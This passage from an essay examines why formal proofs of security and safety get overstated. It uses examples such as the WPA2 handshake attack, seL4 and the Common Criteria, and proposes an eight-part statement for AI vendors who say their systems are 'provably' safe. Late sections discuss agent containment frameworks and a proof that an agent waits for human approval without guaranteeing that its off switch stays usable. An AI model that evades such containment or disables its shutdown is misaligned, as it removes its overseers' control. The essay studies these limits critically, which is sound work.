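The Wi-Fi standard WPA2 failed in a different way. When a device joins a network, the two sides exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Many people took this to mean the connection was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens attacked the handshake successfully without contradicting the proof. An attacker blocks the device's final reply, so the access point resends its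 previous message and the device installs the same key again. Reinstalling the key resets a counter whose values must never repeat under one key, and when they do, the attacker can decrypt some of the traffic.

The key stayed secret throughout the attack, and both sides were who they claimed to be, but the proof did not cover when a device installs the key. Vendors changed their software, and in 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal analysis that included key installation and the counters.

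Verified server software has shown a similar pattern. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that spread data or computation over several machines and came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the layer that sends messages over the network, and others were in specifications and verification tools. The team then built a toolkit to test those places, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Paulson notes that when researchers tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, the bugs they found were also in its unverified parts.

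These cases are good evidence for the value of proofs, but they give little support to the way people summarise them. For AI agents, the equivalent places to look are the code that turns a model's text into an action, the tools, and any way an action can bypass the check.

### Rules that already apply

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, publish one of the clearest accounts of a proof's limits. Their main theorem is that everything the kernel's C code does is allowed by its specification. They list their assumptions alongside it, including that the hardware works, that some hand-written assembly code and the start-up code are correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory are trusted or controlled. They warn that their confidentiality proof does not rule out leaks through timing. The proofs apply to named configurations for particular processors, so a customer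 who changes the settings may have an unverified kernel.

Gerwin Klein, one of the kernel's developers, gave Paulson a list of what they still test: code that the proof assumes to be correct, unverified configurations, speed, how the kernel works with other software, and whether the verified interface is what people intended.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main guidance for aircraft software, calls for developers who rely on formal analysis to use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify the soundness of their method, and describe and justify every assumption. Formal analysis can replace some reviews and tests, but developers must still run tests on the target computer.

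The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, require a security target, a document that identifies the product and version, the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security functions. The highest of the seven assurance levels requires formal descriptions of the design, but independent evaluators must still test the product and look for weaknesses. A certificate can still mislead people who don't read the target. Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at level 4 in 2002, but the requirements were written for a well-managed community of users who were not hostile, so the certificate offered little assurance to anyone connecting it to the internet.

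In advertising law, the meaning of a claim depends on how customers understand it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Under its 1984 policy statement, a company that uses a phrase such as "tests prove" must have at least the level of evidence that the phrase suggests. A correct theorem about a model may therefore not justify an advertisement that reasonable customers would take to describe the product.

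The FTC has applied this approach to AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the agency, the detector was 53 per cent accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text. "Provably aligned" could be harder to police than a percentage, because a company might argue that the phrase is too vague to count as a factual claim.

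### A minimum statement

A developer who calls an AI system "provably" anything should publish a statement with eight parts. The table fills them in for the purchasing team's ledger, assuming the firm has run the tests described earlier.

| Part | Statement for the ledger |
|---|---|
| Exact theorem | In every run of the model, orders placed in a calendar month total at most 2,000 euros |
| System version | The named releases of the ledger and payment tool, with their database settings |
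| Adversary | Agents may request anything, at any time and in any order; nobody else can write to the ledger |
| Assumptions, with evidence | Reserving money is one indivisible step (10,000 pairs of simultaneous requests, none wrongly granted); orders leave only through the payment tool (monthly comparison with the bank statement) |
| Trusted base | The proof checker, the compiler, the database, the operating system and the hardware |
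| Check for vacuity | The month with 2,300 euros of orders breaks the rule, and the proof fails for the old design that allowed it |
| Artefact | The model, the proof files and instructions for rechecking them |
| End of validity | Any change to the ledger, the payment tool or access to the bank account, or a payment missing from the tool's log |

The version matters more for software than for bridges, because a vendor can replace software overnight. Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract deals with this through remote attestation, in which the hardware certifies exactly which program it is running, so both parties can check before they sign. Ciliberto and colleagues also list common misreadings of their framework, such as the belief that it verifies the language model. Other developers could usefully do the same, since they usually know best how people will misunderstand their theorem.

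The statement should label each assumption as proved, tested, audited or only believed. It can include an assumption that has no evidence, as long as the lack of evidence is clear. The customer can then decide whether to investigate the assumption, insure against its being false or walk away.

The check for vacuity takes little effort and would catch Ladkin's always-true specification. The developer first describes a bad trace that the theorem excludes, ideally one that the system could produce without its safeguard. Removing the safeguard from the model should make the proof fail. The developer also needs an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once, because contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion. The developer should then show a run in which the system does something useful, to rule out a proof that succeeds only because the system never acts. If the theorem contains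 numbers, the developer should calculate them for the product's actual settings, as Koblitz and Menezes did for the random-number generator.

The artefact lets other people repeat the check. For a single action it could be very small. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof that its action meets a formal rule. The method turns the rule into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when the rule holds. An equation t = u becomes (t − u)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. If s is the supplier's number, the rule "the order goes to supplier 3 or supplier 7" becomes

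(s − 3)² × (s − 7)².

This is zero for those two suppliers and positive for every other number. For supplier 5, it is 16. The certificate shows that the value is zero, and can do so without revealing which supplier the agent chose. As Gabbay notes, the certificate does not show that the rule is the right one.

### Three claims in words their proofs support

The first claim is that a behavioural contract "holds expected drift below 1 indefinitely". It fails the check for vacuity, because the drift score can never exceed 1. An accurate version would separate what Bhardwaj proved from what the tests measured:

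If the drift score follows the stated equation with constant α, γ and σ, its long-run mean is α/γ. In 1,980 test sessions with seven models, the estimated long-run drift bound was below 0.27. Nobody has shown that the equation holds for other models, longer runs or hostile suppliers. A system with a low drift score could still breach a hard constraint.

"Provably" could describe the first sentence, which concerns an equation. The second sentence, which is more useful to a customer, reports a measurement, so "measured" is the right word for it. The statement would lapse whenever the developer changed the models, the contract, the weights or the reference session, since each can change the score or the constants.

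The second claim is one that a vendor might make after adopting Moon and Varshney's verified framework: "Our agents are provably contained, whatever the model does." The last four words are justified, but "contained" is too broad, and the subject should be the framework:

> Whatever actions the model requests, this release of the framework reads files only in the chosen folder, calls only the listed tools and stops after a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that the verifier, the compiler and the code that reads the model's output work correctly, and that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. Engineers have audited that last assumption but not proved it. The proof does not cover processes that run at the same time, or whether the agent's messages are true.

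This is still a strong claim that a customer could act on. The vendor would have to withdraw it if somebody added a tool that runs arbitrary commands.

The third claim is in the title of Nayebi's paper on "provably corrigible agents". The theorem for a single round supports this:

The proof shows that an agent in a one-decision model waits for human approval if it exactly maximises the stated weighted sum of five scores, but not that the off switch works. If the agent has learned the scores, the theorem limits its chance of failure only when planning is accurate enough and the learned total is nearly exact in every possible history.

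That paper's definition of corrigibility includes keeping the switch usable, which the proof does not establish, so "waits for approval" is more accurate than "corrigible". To make even this narrower claim about a trained agent, a company would need evidence on the largest error in the learned scores. For a claim covering several rounds, it would also have to publish the upper bound on failure for its own case, which might well exceed 100 per cent.

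### What would be left of "provably aligned"

Under this standard, hardly anyone could call a system "provably aligned". A developer who used the phrase to mean that a system has the right values would need a formal statement of those values and a model of the agent and its surroundings, with evidence for both the statement and the model. Most agents could not be called "provably safe" either, though that claim is less ambitious. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task.

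Some researchers might object that they need a name for their goal. Russell used "provably aligned" in this way, and a standard for finished claims need not stop anyone from saying that a research programme is working towards provably aligned AI. The phrase becomes a problem when readers cannot tell whether it describes what the programme aims to achieve or what it has achieved.

A more serious worry is that strict rules could discourage partial work. VIPER's proofs were incomplete, yet they exposed errors in the specifications. Brock and Hunt rejected the claim of verification, but they also judged that the team had specified the chip's behaviour more thoroughly than traditional engineering would have allowed. A rule that developers must prove everything or keep quiet would waste such work. But the minimum statement requires only an account of which parts of a proof are complete, so it leaves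 room for what Brock and Hunt's title calls "partial verification".

Developers can use other, narrower terms, such as "provably within budget" for a payment tool, "machine-checked" for a protocol or "tested on 3,000 tasks" for an agent. But the meanings of such terms can vary too. Cohn used "verification" to mean a complete formal proof, while *The Singapore Consensus* also counts qualitative justifications that a system meets its specification. A developer could replace "provably safe" with "verified" and mislead just as many people. A narrower term helps only if it comes with a statement of what was proved, checked or tested, as in "verified never to read files outside this folder".

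A company that meets this standard by advertising "provably within budget, under the following assumptions" may also lose customers to one that advertises "provably aligned" and publishes nothing. Honest vendors can't solve that alone, but buyers can help by making the eight-part statement a condition of purchase. If Charter Technologies' licence had come with a one-page statement showing which of VIPER's links had a proof, the firm would have known what it was buying before it paid.
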